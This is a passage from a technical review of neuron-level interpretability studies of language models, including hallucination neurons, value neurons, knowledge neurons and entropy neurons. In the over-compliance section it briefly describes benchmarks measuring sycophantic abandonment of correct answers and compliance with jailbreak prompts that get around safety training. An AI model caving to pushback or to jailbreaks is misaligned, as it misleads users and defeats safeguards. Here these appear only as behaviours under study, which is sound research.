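The score compares lengths and ignores direction. If one neuron writes 10 units in one direction and another writes 8 units in the opposite direction, the block's output is 2 units long and the neurons score 5 and 4. A high score therefore means that a neuron is very active compared with the block's total output, not that the neuron supplies a large share of that output.

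Gao and colleagues averaged the scores over the answer tokens of each response, and separately over its other tokens. They then trained a linear classifier with an L1 penalty to recognise the answer tokens of false answers. The negative examples were the answer tokens of true answers and the non-answer tokens of all responses, so that the classifier would not pick neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact or writes fluent text. The neurons with positive weights are the hallucination neurons.

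The strength of the penalty determines how many neurons are selected. It was chosen to maximize the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. This steers the selection away from neurons the model needs to answer questions. It also means we can't treat good TriviaQA performance under suppression as an independent finding.

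The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent, with the accuracy of classifiers trained on equally many random neurons in brackets:

| Model | Neurons selected, per thousand | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.01 | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
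| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

NQ-Open contains general questions, and BioASQ contains biomedical ones. The classifiers were not trained on either dataset, but they still outperformed random neurons on both in every model. In Gemma-3-4B, the selected set contains about 35 of the model's 348,160 MLP neurons.

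The NonExist questions ask about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist. The only faithful reply is a refusal, so a classifier may only need to tell answers from refusals, which would explain how random neurons reach 80.9% accuracy in Mistral-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the selected neurons scored below 50% on this test.

The training data also allow a simpler explanation of the other results. The true and false answers come from different questions, and questions that a model always gets wrong are probably about more obscure subjects. A classifier could do well by detecting obscurity. Comparing true and false answers to the same question would rule this out, but the filter removed every question with mixed results.

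Gao and colleagues also applied the classifiers, without retraining, to the chat models' base models. The AUC was well above chance in all six, and above 0.86 on TriviaQA for the Mistral models. They conclude that the neurons emerge during pre-training, before a model learns to act as an assistant. The transfer is good evidence that the predictive signal existed by the end of pre-training. They also report that the neurons' weights changed less than average in later training, measured by the angle between old and new weights. However, an update of a given size turns a long weight vector less than a short one, so neurons with long vectors tend to show less change on this measure. Long output vectors also raise a neuron's CETT score.

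### Over-compliance

To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 3 while the model was running. They suspected that hallucination is one form of over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety, and chose four benchmarks to test this:

- FalseQA asks questions with a false premise.
- FaithEval supplies a passage of invented facts and asks about it.
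- A sycophancy test challenges the model's answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and counts how often it abandons a correct one.
- A jailbreak test combines 390 forbidden questions with prompts designed to get around safety training.

Compliance generally rose with $\alpha$ in all six models. The average slope was about 3.0 percentage points per unit of $\alpha$ in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. At these rates, tripling the activations raises compliance by 5 to 6 points, and zeroing them lowers it by 2 to 3. The rise was not always steady, and in Gemma-3-4B sycophancy first rose and then fell as $\alpha$ increased.

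The best evidence for the over-compliance account is that amplifying the neurons raised compliance, while suppressing them generally lowered it. General damage could also make a model more compliant, because a damaged model is worse at detecting false premises, but it should do so whether the neurons are amplified or suppressed.

However, Gao and colleagues describe comparing the selected neurons with random ones only for detection, not for scaling. They also do not report whether suppressing the neurons reduces false answers on ordinary factual questions, as the name "hallucination neurons" suggests it should. One of the four measures is also debatable, because they count FaithEval answers as over-compliant if they follow the supplied passage, even though the benchmark's own answer key marks those answers as correct.

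### Transfer between domains

In April 2026, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested the neurons on a wider range of tasks. They trained a separate classifier for each of six domains in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then tested every classifier on every domain. Their score for each neuron is its activation times the length of its output vector, without the division by the block's total output, so the study is not an exact repeat of the original method. The AUCs, averaged over the five models, were:

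| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
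| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The average AUC is 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Vaddi and Vaddi describe this as a loss of 28% of the classifier's power, but the loss is 78% when measured from the chance level of 0.5. The weak code results don't explain the drop, since the averages without code are 0.82 and 0.59.

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains involve different populations of hallucination neurons, but their domains differ in task type as well as subject. The general questions come from TriviaQA and have free-form answers. The financial task is to label a sentence's sentiment, and the code task is to say whether a program has a security flaw. A wrong label on either of these two tasks is an error, but hardly a hallucination in the original sense of an invented fact.

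Legal and science classifiers transfer best, working fairly well on each other's questions. Vaddi and Vaddi attribute this to shared logical reasoning, but the answer format could also explain it, because these are the only two domains in which the model picks from four or five written options.

Format could also explain some of the worst transfers. In the Nemotron model, the code classifier had an AUC of 0.210 on moral questions, so it usually ranked wrong answers as safer than right ones. Both tasks have two possible answers. If a model usually errs by saying "yes" on one task and "no" on the other, a classifier that had only learned to detect "yes" would do well on the first and worse than chance on the second. Testing legal, financial and scientific questions in one common format would separate the effect of subject from that of format.

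### The null result

Vaddi and Vaddi also scaled the neurons, on 200 held-out questions per domain in three models: Qwen2.5-3B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing the neurons selected for a domain raised the hallucination rate in that domain by 0.19 percentage points ($p = 0.316$), or about 7 more wrong answers in 3,600 across all six domains and three models. Tripling their activations lowered the rate by 0.06 points. Scaling random neurons had practically no effect either.

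This null result is fairly precise. A change of 0.0019 with a $p$-value of 0.316 implies a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to +0.6 points. This rules out a substantial average reduction in hallucinations.

The experiment can miss small changes inside the model because Vaddi and Vaddi always took the most likely next token, and five of the six tasks have a fixed set of answers. An intervention could lower the probability of a wrong option from 80% to 60% without changing the answer. Measuring these probabilities would show whether the neurons have an influence too weak to change the answer.

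Vaddi and Vaddi interpret the neurons as markers of hallucination that are not sufficient to control it. They also warn that suppressing the wrong domain's neurons may increase hallucinations, because some classifiers had an AUC below 0.5 when transferred to another domain. Their own experiment does not support this warning, since zeroing neurons from other domains raised the hallucination rate by only 0.0001.

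### Five diagnostics

In a September 2026 re-examination, Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection in Gemma-3-4B and its medical relative, MedGemma-4B, on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. Detection held up in all six combinations of model and dataset, with AUCs from 0.612 to 0.974, although each classifier used only two to nine neurons.

Cavus and colleagues report that detection exceeded the original results on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they compare their AUC minus 0.5 with the original difference in accuracy between selected and random neurons. Comparing accuracies for the same model, Gemma-3-4B, is fairer and suggests that detection replicated at about the original level. On TriviaQA, Cavus and colleagues reached a balanced accuracy of 71.2%, against 76.9% in the original. When they applied the TriviaQA classifier to the other two datasets, as Gao and colleagues had done, they got 78.1%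 on BioASQ (originally 71.0%) and 65.3% on NQ-Open (originally 70.7%).

Cavus and colleagues then applied five diagnostics, which they label D1 to D5, to find out whether the selected neurons are special. The first three examine the selection within one dataset. The results for Gemma-3-4B were:

| Diagnostic | Warning sign | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1: selected neurons that correlate above 0.7 with an unselected one | Over about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
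| D2: average IoU between selections on resampled data | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| D3: selected neurons that also rank at the top with an L2 penalty | Below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

None of the nine results meets the threshold. D1 and D3 both check whether the L1 penalty arbitrarily kept single neurons from correlated groups, where an L2 penalty would spread the weight across the group. D2 measures how stable the selection is across samples of questions. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons are representatives of larger clusters.

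The numbers support this conclusion, but D1 alone would not establish it. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half their variance, so one may be a poor substitute for the other. Some of the correlation may come from the CETT formula, which divides the score of every neuron in a block by the size of the block's output, so all the scores rise together when that output is small. Computing D1 for random neurons would show how much correlation is normal. Removing the selected neurons and training a new classifier on the rest would test directly whether substitutes exist.

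D4 compares the effect of scaling the selected neurons with that of scaling equally many random neurons in the same layers. Cavus and colleagues used 500 held-out questions and five random seeds:

| Model and dataset | Neurons | Zeroed | Unmodified | Doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, TriviaQA | 9 | 47.2% | 49.6% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma-4B, BioASQ | 7 | 47.7% | 48.6% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

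Zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in one model and 0.9 in the other. Both drops are statistically significant by McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right. In both models, accuracy was also lower than after zeroing the random neurons.

Cavus and colleagues take this to confirm a causal effect beyond the random baseline. But McNemar's test compared the zeroed model with the unmodified one, not with the random control. In Gemma, zeroing the random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, only 1.0 point less than zeroing the selected neurons did. Cavus and colleagues report no test of that difference.

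It is also surprising that accuracy was highest in both models when the neurons were left alone. If the neurons cause false answers, we might expect suppressing them to raise accuracy and amplifying them to lower it. A slight general disturbance would lower accuracy in both cases, and Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the model's other abilities remained intact.

Cavus and colleagues (D5) repeated the selection on different datasets and models and counted the shared neurons. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none, so no neuron appeared in all three selections. Gemma on TriviaQA and MedGemma on BioASQ shared three neurons. One of these, neuron 4,146 of layer 16, was also among the four shared by TriviaQA and BioASQ, so they suggest ablating it by itself in future work.

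Four shared neurons are far more than random selection from 348,160 neurons would produce. The absence of a universal neuron is less informative, because the NQ-Open set has only four members and the selection is unstable even within a dataset. The sets selected on TriviaQA and BioASQ had an IoU of 0.286, but even sets selected on two samples of TriviaQA questions reached only 0.47. Much of the disagreement between datasets may therefore come from the selection method rather than from differences between subjects.

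The classifiers transferred better than the neurons. The one trained on NQ-Open had an AUC of 0.809 on BioASQ, although the overlap analysis found no neurons shared by the two datasets. Different neurons can evidently carry related information, as in the constructed example of a signal spread over every coordinate. The classifier's balanced accuracy on BioASQ was only 54.0%, however. It still mostly ranked the answers correctly, but its threshold for calling an answer a hallucination did not suit the new dataset.

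These transfers also help in interpreting the April study. The hallucination signal carried over between three sets of factual questions, one of them biomedical, but mostly failed to carry over from factual questions to tasks such as labelling sentiment or finding flaws in code. The two results are compatible if the neurons detect something about recalling facts.

### Why the intervention results differ

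The three scaling experiments measured different things:

| | Gao and colleagues | Vaddi and Vaddi | Cavus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Six, 4B to 70B | Three, 3B to 8B | Two, both 4B |
| Outcome | Compliance on four benchmarks | Wrong answers in six domains | Correct answers on one dataset per model |
| Questions | 390 in the jailbreak test | 200 per domain | 500, with five seeds |
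| Effect of suppression | Compliance generally fell | No detectable change | Accuracy fell by 2.4 and 0.9 points |

Differences in which models were tested can't explain all of the disagreement. The original study and the one with the null result both included Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the original and the September study both included Gemma-3-4B.

The outcome measure is a more likely reason. Suppose suppression makes a model more willing to say it doesn't know. Its compliance would fall, as Gao and colleagues found. Its accuracy would stay the same if it declined only questions it would have got wrong, and would drop slightly if it also declined a few it would have got right. Cavus and colleagues count every refusal as incorrect, so their measure doesn't separate cautious refusals from false answers. Counting correct answers, false answers and refusals separately would show which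 changed.

The null result and the 2.4-point drop may be compatible. Vaddi and Vaddi averaged over six domains, only one of which was TriviaQA. If suppression increased wrong answers by 2.4 points on TriviaQA and had no effect elsewhere, the average increase would be 0.4 points, which is within the 95% interval of their result. Separate figures for each domain would therefore be more informative than the average.

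The two groups also selected neurons differently. Gao and colleagues tuned the penalty partly to preserve performance on TriviaQA, whereas Cavus and colleagues used one fixed penalty. The set from Cavus and colleagues was therefore more likely to include neurons the model needs to answer questions.

Neither re-test repeated the four compliance benchmarks. The over-compliance claim therefore still depends on the original experiments, which lacked a random control for scaling.

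### The value neurons

Nell Watson has also tested the value neurons independently. In the later version of their paper, Xu and colleagues thank her for an "independent pre-registered replication" that they say improved their understanding of the results. Pre-registration means recording hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the data, which in a pruning sweep would prevent researchers from choosing the most favourable layer or pruning ratio afterwards.

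Xu and colleagues don't say which models Watson tested, whether the replication covered the pruning sweep, the ablations or both, or whether it found the same effects. The acknowledgement alone is therefore not evidence for or against value neurons. The sentence before it names two open confounds, large activations and the stability of the probe across sampled responses, but Xu and colleagues don't attribute either to Watson.

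The paper's claims about the ablation experiments became more cautious between its two versions. The February 2026 version called the value neurons "critical for reasoning" and described even a sparse set of them as "vital". The later version says the neurons "might be necessary", and its list of limitations describes the interventions as offering "preliminary insights".

The later version makes weaker claims than the first, even though its experiments are more extensive. The first version compared the value neurons only with random ones. The later version adds the next-token probe, the weight-based selections and the outlier controls, and it extends the pruning sweep to programming problems and instruction-following. These additions still don't show what the value neurons contribute, and the later wording, "might be necessary", leaves that open, unlike the earlier "critical for reasoning".

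However, Xu and colleagues still refer to "causal evidence" in the abstract of the later version and still use the word "confirm" in its conclusion. Someone who reads only those parts would take away a stronger claim than the one in the detailed discussion of the ablations.

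## When does a set of neurons count as the mechanism of a behaviour?

A set of neurons can predict a behaviour and be necessary for it without being its mechanism. The value neurons, for example, predict success, and the model fails when researchers zero them, but it may fail for reasons unrelated to its expectation of success. To claim that neurons are the mechanism, researchers also have to identify which parts of the model write the signal into them and which later parts read it, and predict how much and in which direction the output changes when the signal changes.

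The size of the neurons' effect matters because a model may produce a behaviour through several routes at once. If changing a word in the prompt shifts the gap between the model's scores for two answers by 10 units, and giving only the selected neurons their values from the changed prompt shifts it by 1, those neurons are on a real but minor route.

### Knowledge neurons

An early claim of this strength concerned facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the MLP neurons that BERT uses to complete sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They gave each neuron the score

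$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha,$$

where $\bar w$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P$ is the probability of the right answer as a function of that activation. They kept the neurons that scored highly on most rewordings of the same fact, and found 4.13 per fact on average. That number says little about how compactly BERT stores facts, because they adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average was between two and five.

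Zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. For neurons chosen only for their high activation, both changes were under 2%. The zeroing result is close to circular, because the integral used to select the neurons equals $P(\bar w) - P(0)$, the drop in probability from zeroing that one neuron. The doubling result is better evidence, because the selection didn't guarantee it. These changes are relative, so zeroing would lower a probability of 50% to about 35%, and the right answer might still be the model's first choice.

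Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts in the model. They subtracted the old answer's word vector from the neurons' output weights and added eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, but never when they edited random neurons. However, this edit could work with any neurons that are active on the prompt, whether or not they held the old fact. The random neurons may have been inactive, so highly active neurons would have been a better control.

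In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. For the choice between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those", it led to just two neurons, one for each number. The search therefore finds influential neurons whether or not the behaviour involves a fact. Suppressing neurons found this way shifted BERT's probabilities but had little effect on which word it ranked first.

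Niu and colleagues also proposed two tests for edited facts. If an edit makes a model complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". And an edit about what a dentist does for a toothache should still hold when the prompt says "tooth pain" instead. ROME, a well-known editing method that changes MLP weights, failed both tests. These failures are evidence against the idea that a model stores each fact in one place and uses it for every sentence about that fact. They are compatible with the narrower claim that the neurons help to complete one kind of sentence, which is closer to what the original experiments tested.

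Hase and colleagues (2023), whom Niu and colleagues cite, also found that the places where causal tracing located a fact did not predict where an edit would succeed. Causal tracing corrupts the input and then restores activations in one part of the model at a time. One possible reason for the mismatch is that an edit can overwrite a signal anywhere along its route to the output, so a successful edit doesn't show where the signal came from.

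### Testing a set by keeping it

Zeroing shows what a model loses without a set of neurons. The opposite test keeps the set and removes everything else. Arora and colleagues used both in their study of verb agreement. Their measure, $m$, is how much higher the model scores the right verb form than the wrong one. Write $m(X)$ for its value when only the components in $X$ work normally and the others are fixed at their averages. For a circuit $C$ in a model $M$, with $\bar C$ for everything outside the circuit,

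$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the full model scores 4, the circuit alone scores 3.6, the rest of the model alone scores 2, and the score with both removed is 0. The faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9, so the circuit is nearly sufficient. The completeness is 2/4 = 0.5, because the rest of the model reaches half the full score without the circuit. A pruning sweep resembles only the faithfulness test, and it tests a probe instead of the model.

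Arora and colleagues found a circuit of roughly 200 MLP neurons that matches circuits of learned features, such as those of sparse autoencoders, in size and in both scores. Many researchers had assumed that single neurons are too mixed to form small circuits and that learned features were necessary. Part of the improvement came from a better way of ranking neurons, which multiplies each neuron's activation by a gradient computed as if the model's nonlinear steps were fixed at their current values. Neurons also avoid a weakness of learned features, which reconstruct the model's activations only approximately.

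In a second task, the model had to identify a city's state and then name that state's capital. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for single steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and changed the model's answer by steering them. This intervention tests what the neurons represent, as well as whether the model's answer depends on them.

These results are good evidence that a small set of MLP neurons can control a behaviour. They are weaker evidence that a small set of value neurons can, because circuits made of coordinates from the MLP's output were about 100 times larger than those made of MLP neurons.

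### Neurons that can replace one another

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for small groups of neurons without choosing a behaviour first. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, recorded the most influential MLP neurons for each prediction, and grouped neurons into "communities" if they were influential on the same prompts unusually often.

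They then tested the communities on new prompts, using KL divergence to measure how far an intervention moved the next-token probabilities (0 means no change). To pass, a community had to be necessary, meaning that removing it caused a divergence of at least 0.7, and sufficient within its layers, meaning that removing the other MLP neurons there caused at most 0.2. In both tests, they left in place the few neurons that were among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts. A third test checked that removing the community together with the other MLP neurons in its layers had any effect.

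One community of six neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Without them, the model's top continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" changes from "essential" to "crucial". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six caused a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Keeping only these six neurons and four of the widely used ones, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

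Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly all the MLP neurons in the same layers, which gave a median of 3.15. The other neurons in those layers probably push the model's output toward different words when the six no longer counteract them.

To see how the six work together, Shilov and colleagues tried all 64 ways of keeping some and removing the others, on 100 prompts where the community had passed the tests. These are some of the results:

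| Community neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 4.56 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| All except layer 14 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All six | 0.06 |

The layer-14 neuron alone produces most of the group's effect, yet removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Removing any one of the other five also makes almost no difference, so anyone who ablated the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

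Behaviours this compact seem to be a minority. At least one community passed all the tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for random groupings. Only 3.3% of prompts had a community that passed across twelve or more layers. The search may have missed some groups, especially because it looked only at the last token of each prompt. The tests also don't show what activates the neurons or how later layers use their output, so even for the "an" community they identify only part of the mechanism.

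The six neurons were redundant before any intervention, but a model can also compensate in response to an ablation. McGrath and colleagues (2023) and Rushing and Nanda (2024) reported that after researchers remove a component, later ones can change their output and make up for some of the loss. For example, an attention head might normally add 2 to the right answer's score. If later layers add an extra 1.5 when the head is removed, the score drops by only 0.5. The head's contribution when the model runs normally is 2, while 0.5 is the net loss from removing it. A researcher can separate the two by repeating the ablation with the later components fixed at their original outputs.

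A model can compensate for zeroed neurons, so a small loss doesn't show that it wasn't using them. Compensation can't explain the large losses from zeroing value neurons, since it would have made those losses smaller.

### Different sets with the same effect

*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) tests whether the units a probe picks out are the only ones responsible for an effect. It studies Mamba, a type of language model that carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. A gate controls how strongly each token is written into the summary, and it opens unusually wide at the start of a text and at line breaks. In Mamba-2, the second version, groups of channels called heads share a gate.

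In a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, about 5% of the heads had gates that responded specifically to the start of a text. Ablating these heads made the model much worse at predicting the next few tokens. It also reduced the model's score from 30 out of 30 to 0 on a test of finding a fact hidden in a long passage.

Jiang and Zhang then ablated a second set of heads, which a different rule had selected for high activation, and did at least as much damage. The two sets shared 13 of 254 heads, about the 5% expected by chance. They conclude that the probe had found a circuit, but not the only one.

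The two sets may instead be parts of a single larger circuit, since removing either one did great harm. If they were substitutes for each other, removing one should have done little harm, as with single neurons in the "an" community. On either reading, the specialists aren't the whole mechanism, and one couldn't tell this from the size of the damage.

Another of their results is more directly relevant to value neurons. The probe had used the gate signal to choose the heads. Disturbing that signal raised the prediction error by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the output of the same heads raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. On average, an increase of 0.16 nats lowers the probability of the right token by about 15%, and an increase of 1.5 nats lowers it to less than a quarter of its original value. So the heads matter a great deal for prediction, but mostly because of something other than the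 signal used to select them.

In the first version of Mamba, where each channel has its own gate, the units that the probe selected did carry the effect. Jiang and Zhang suggest that sharing a gate forces each Mamba-2 head to serve several purposes at once.

### Interactions that patching can miss

Many circuit studies use activation patching, which replaces one component's output with its output on another prompt. They usually patch one place at a time and combine the results into an explanation. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) examines when such results can be combined.

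Take two attention heads, A and B, where A's output feeds into B. Summarise their outputs as numbers $a$ and $b$, with normal values $a_0$ and $b_0$, and assume that B responds to A according to $b = ma + c$. Patching A changes $a$, and $b$ follows along that line. Patching B changes $b$ and leaves $a$ at $a_0$. The experiment never reaches any other combination, so it can't detect the interaction

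$$g = (a - a_0)(b - ma - c),$$

which is zero in both cases. Adding any multiple of $g$ to an explanation leaves all its predictions for these experiments unchanged.

For instance, let $a_0 = b_0 = 0$ and let B copy A, so that $b = a$. Suppose the output is $y = a + b$ under one theory and $y = a + b + a(b - a)$ under another. Patching A to 1 gives 2 under both theories, and patching B to 1 gives 1 under both. But if we set A to 1 and hold B at 0, the first theory predicts 1 and the second predicts 0.

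Patching one place at a time misses more as the number of components grows. With straight-line connections and theories that are polynomials of degree three or less, it misses 30% of the possible terms for two components and 71.4% for five. Real connections are not exactly straight lines, and in recordings from GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single patches always showed some trace of an interaction of this kind. But when Kadu and colleagues patched both places together, the interaction's mean-square effect was more than ten times as large in 171 of 185 runs.

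They recommend measuring how much B's effect changes once A has changed:

$$\big[y(a',b') - y(a',b_0)\big] - \big[y(a_0,b') - y(a_0,b_0)\big],$$

where $a'$ and $b'$ are the patched values. In the example, this is 0 for the first theory and 1 for the second.

Kadu and colleagues applied the test to a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Changing an earlier head in the circuit altered the effect of a later one by only 2.6% of its usual size in the median run. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts also met its criteria for a small change. The usual assumption seems to hold for this pair of heads, although they treat the result as exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

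Nobody has run this test on value neurons. Xu and colleagues zeroed them in one layer at a time, so their results can't show whether the neurons in layer 3 would have the same effect if those in layer 2 were changed.

### Following grammatical number from subject to verb

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied the signal in the Pythia models for whether a subject is singular or plural. They traced it most of the way from the neurons that write it to those that read it. To choose "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", the model has to carry this signal from "keys" past the singular "cabinet".

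The final circuit for the 1-billion-parameter model has 18 MLP neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and are most active on plural nouns. The head moves the signal to the end of the phrase, where the other eight neurons influence the choice of verb, some toward the correct form and some away from it.

The experiments also measure the size of the effect. Yao and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds of the right verb over the wrong one, which averages 3.48 in the intact model, or about 32 to 1. They changed the circuit in two ways:

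| Condition | Log odds of the original verb | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.48 | 32 to 1 in favour |
| Circuit fixed at its average | 0.76 | 2 to 1 in favour |
| Circuit's activations taken from the sentence with the other number | −2.29 | 10 to 1 against |
| Subject itself changed to the other number | −3.48 | 32 to 1 against |

Fixing the circuit's activations at their average removes 78% of the preference. Swapping in its activations from the other sentence shifts the preference by 5.77, which is 83% of the 6.96 shift produced by changing the subject itself. The swap is more informative because general damage could weaken the preference but would be unlikely to reverse it so strongly. On natural sentences from Wikipedia, the two percentages were 73% and 82%.

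Inside the attention head, the signal is a single number. Swapping one direction in the head's 256-dimensional output had about the same effect as swapping the whole output, and swapping the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect. This direction is a weighted combination of coordinates rather than a single coordinate.

The circuit also changed during training. The models learned agreement within the first 2% of training, when the signal was spread over many neurons. In most runs, the number of neurons needed for half the effect then fell, though not steadily, while accuracy stayed about the same. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the number dropped from 42 to 21 but was back at 41 at a later checkpoint. The main attention head changed too. A later version of a model can therefore implement the same behaviour with different neurons, so the partial overlap between value neurons before and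 after reinforcement learning isn't in itself evidence against them.

This detailed account covers only one route. A second attention head also carries some of the signal. Yao and colleagues left out the first layer's MLP because ablating it damages everything, but that MLP may create the signal. They also chose some of the neurons by hand, and the circuit fails on some sentences with an added adverb.

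### Entropy neurons

The nearest precedent for value neurons is a set of neurons that regulate how confident a model is in its next word. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues call these entropy neurons, because entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread over possible next tokens. Their paper, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024), uses the model's weights to explain how the neurons regulate confidence.

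The entropy neurons are MLP neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small. They have large output weights, but their output has almost no direct effect on any token's score. The model computes these scores by multiplying its 768-dimensional hidden state by a matrix with one row per token. Stolfo and colleagues found about a dozen directions that this matrix maps to nearly zero, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those directions.

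They still affect the output because the model normalises the hidden state before computing the scores. If a neuron adds $n\,w$ to a hidden state $x$, the scores become approximately

$$\frac{W_U\,(x + n\,w)}{\mathrm{sd}(x + n\,w)} \approx \frac{W_U\,x}{\mathrm{sd}(x + n\,w)},$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix and sd is the standard deviation of the vector's entries. (The formula leaves out the step that subtracts the mean.) The neuron's contribution vanishes from the numerator but remains in the denominator. When it makes the hidden state longer, all the scores shrink by the same factor. Their order stays the same while the probabilities become more even.

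The formula predicts the size of the effect. Suppose the hidden state has length 3 and the neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The new length is 5, so the scores shrink to 60% of their original size. If the top two tokens were 5 points apart, they are now 3 apart, and the top token's probability falls from 99.3% to 95.3%. When the top token is correct, the prediction error rises from 0.007 to 0.049. When the other token is correct, the error falls from 5.0 to 3.0. The neuron therefore raises the error slightly on most tokens and reduces it by much more on confident mistakes, a pattern Stolfo and colleagues measured in one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small.

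One experiment fixed neurons at their average activation, first letting the normalisation denominator change and then holding it at its original value. The effect on prediction error was about the same either way for random neurons, but holding the denominator made it much smaller for entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction. The entropy neurons therefore act mainly through normalisation. Similar neurons exist in several other model families, including Llama 2.

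Stolfo and colleagues studied what activates entropy neurons on repeated text, where models become very confident. Attention heads called induction heads find the earlier copy and predict that the text will continue the same way. When the researchers stopped three of these heads from attending to the earlier copy, one entropy neuron's activation fell almost to its level on unrepeated text. Preventing this neuron from rising above its average activation lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so it normally limits the confidence that repetition creates. The steps linking these middle-layer heads to the neuron in the last layer remain mostly unknown.

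The direction of an effect isn't always obvious from a neuron's description. Limiting two other entropy neurons in the same way slightly raised the entropy. The study also describes "token frequency neurons", one of which moves predictions toward the overall frequencies of words. It does this by suppressing common words, because the model on average predicts them more often than they occur.

Entropy neurons regulate a model's confidence in the next word, not in its final answer, so they don't show that the model tracks its chance of success. They are, however, an example of a scalar signal whose effect on the output is known and whose source is partly known.

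### The value neurons by the same standard

| Neurons | What writes the signal | What reads it | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | Not traced | Not traced | Right answer about 30% less or more likely |
| "An" community | Not traced | Not traced | Without it, words that don't fit "an" |
| Agreement circuit | Ten neurons at the subject | One head, then eight neurons | 83% of the effect of changing the subject |
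| Entropy neurons | Induction heads, in repeated text | Final normalisation | Confidence changes, top word rarely does |
| Value neurons | Not traced | Not traced | Accuracy falls when zeroed |

The value neurons have passed a removal test, but the experiments don't identify which signal the model lost. The only attempt to trace a component that reads the signal is the experiment on coordinate 1,517, which zeroed a fifth of all coordinates.

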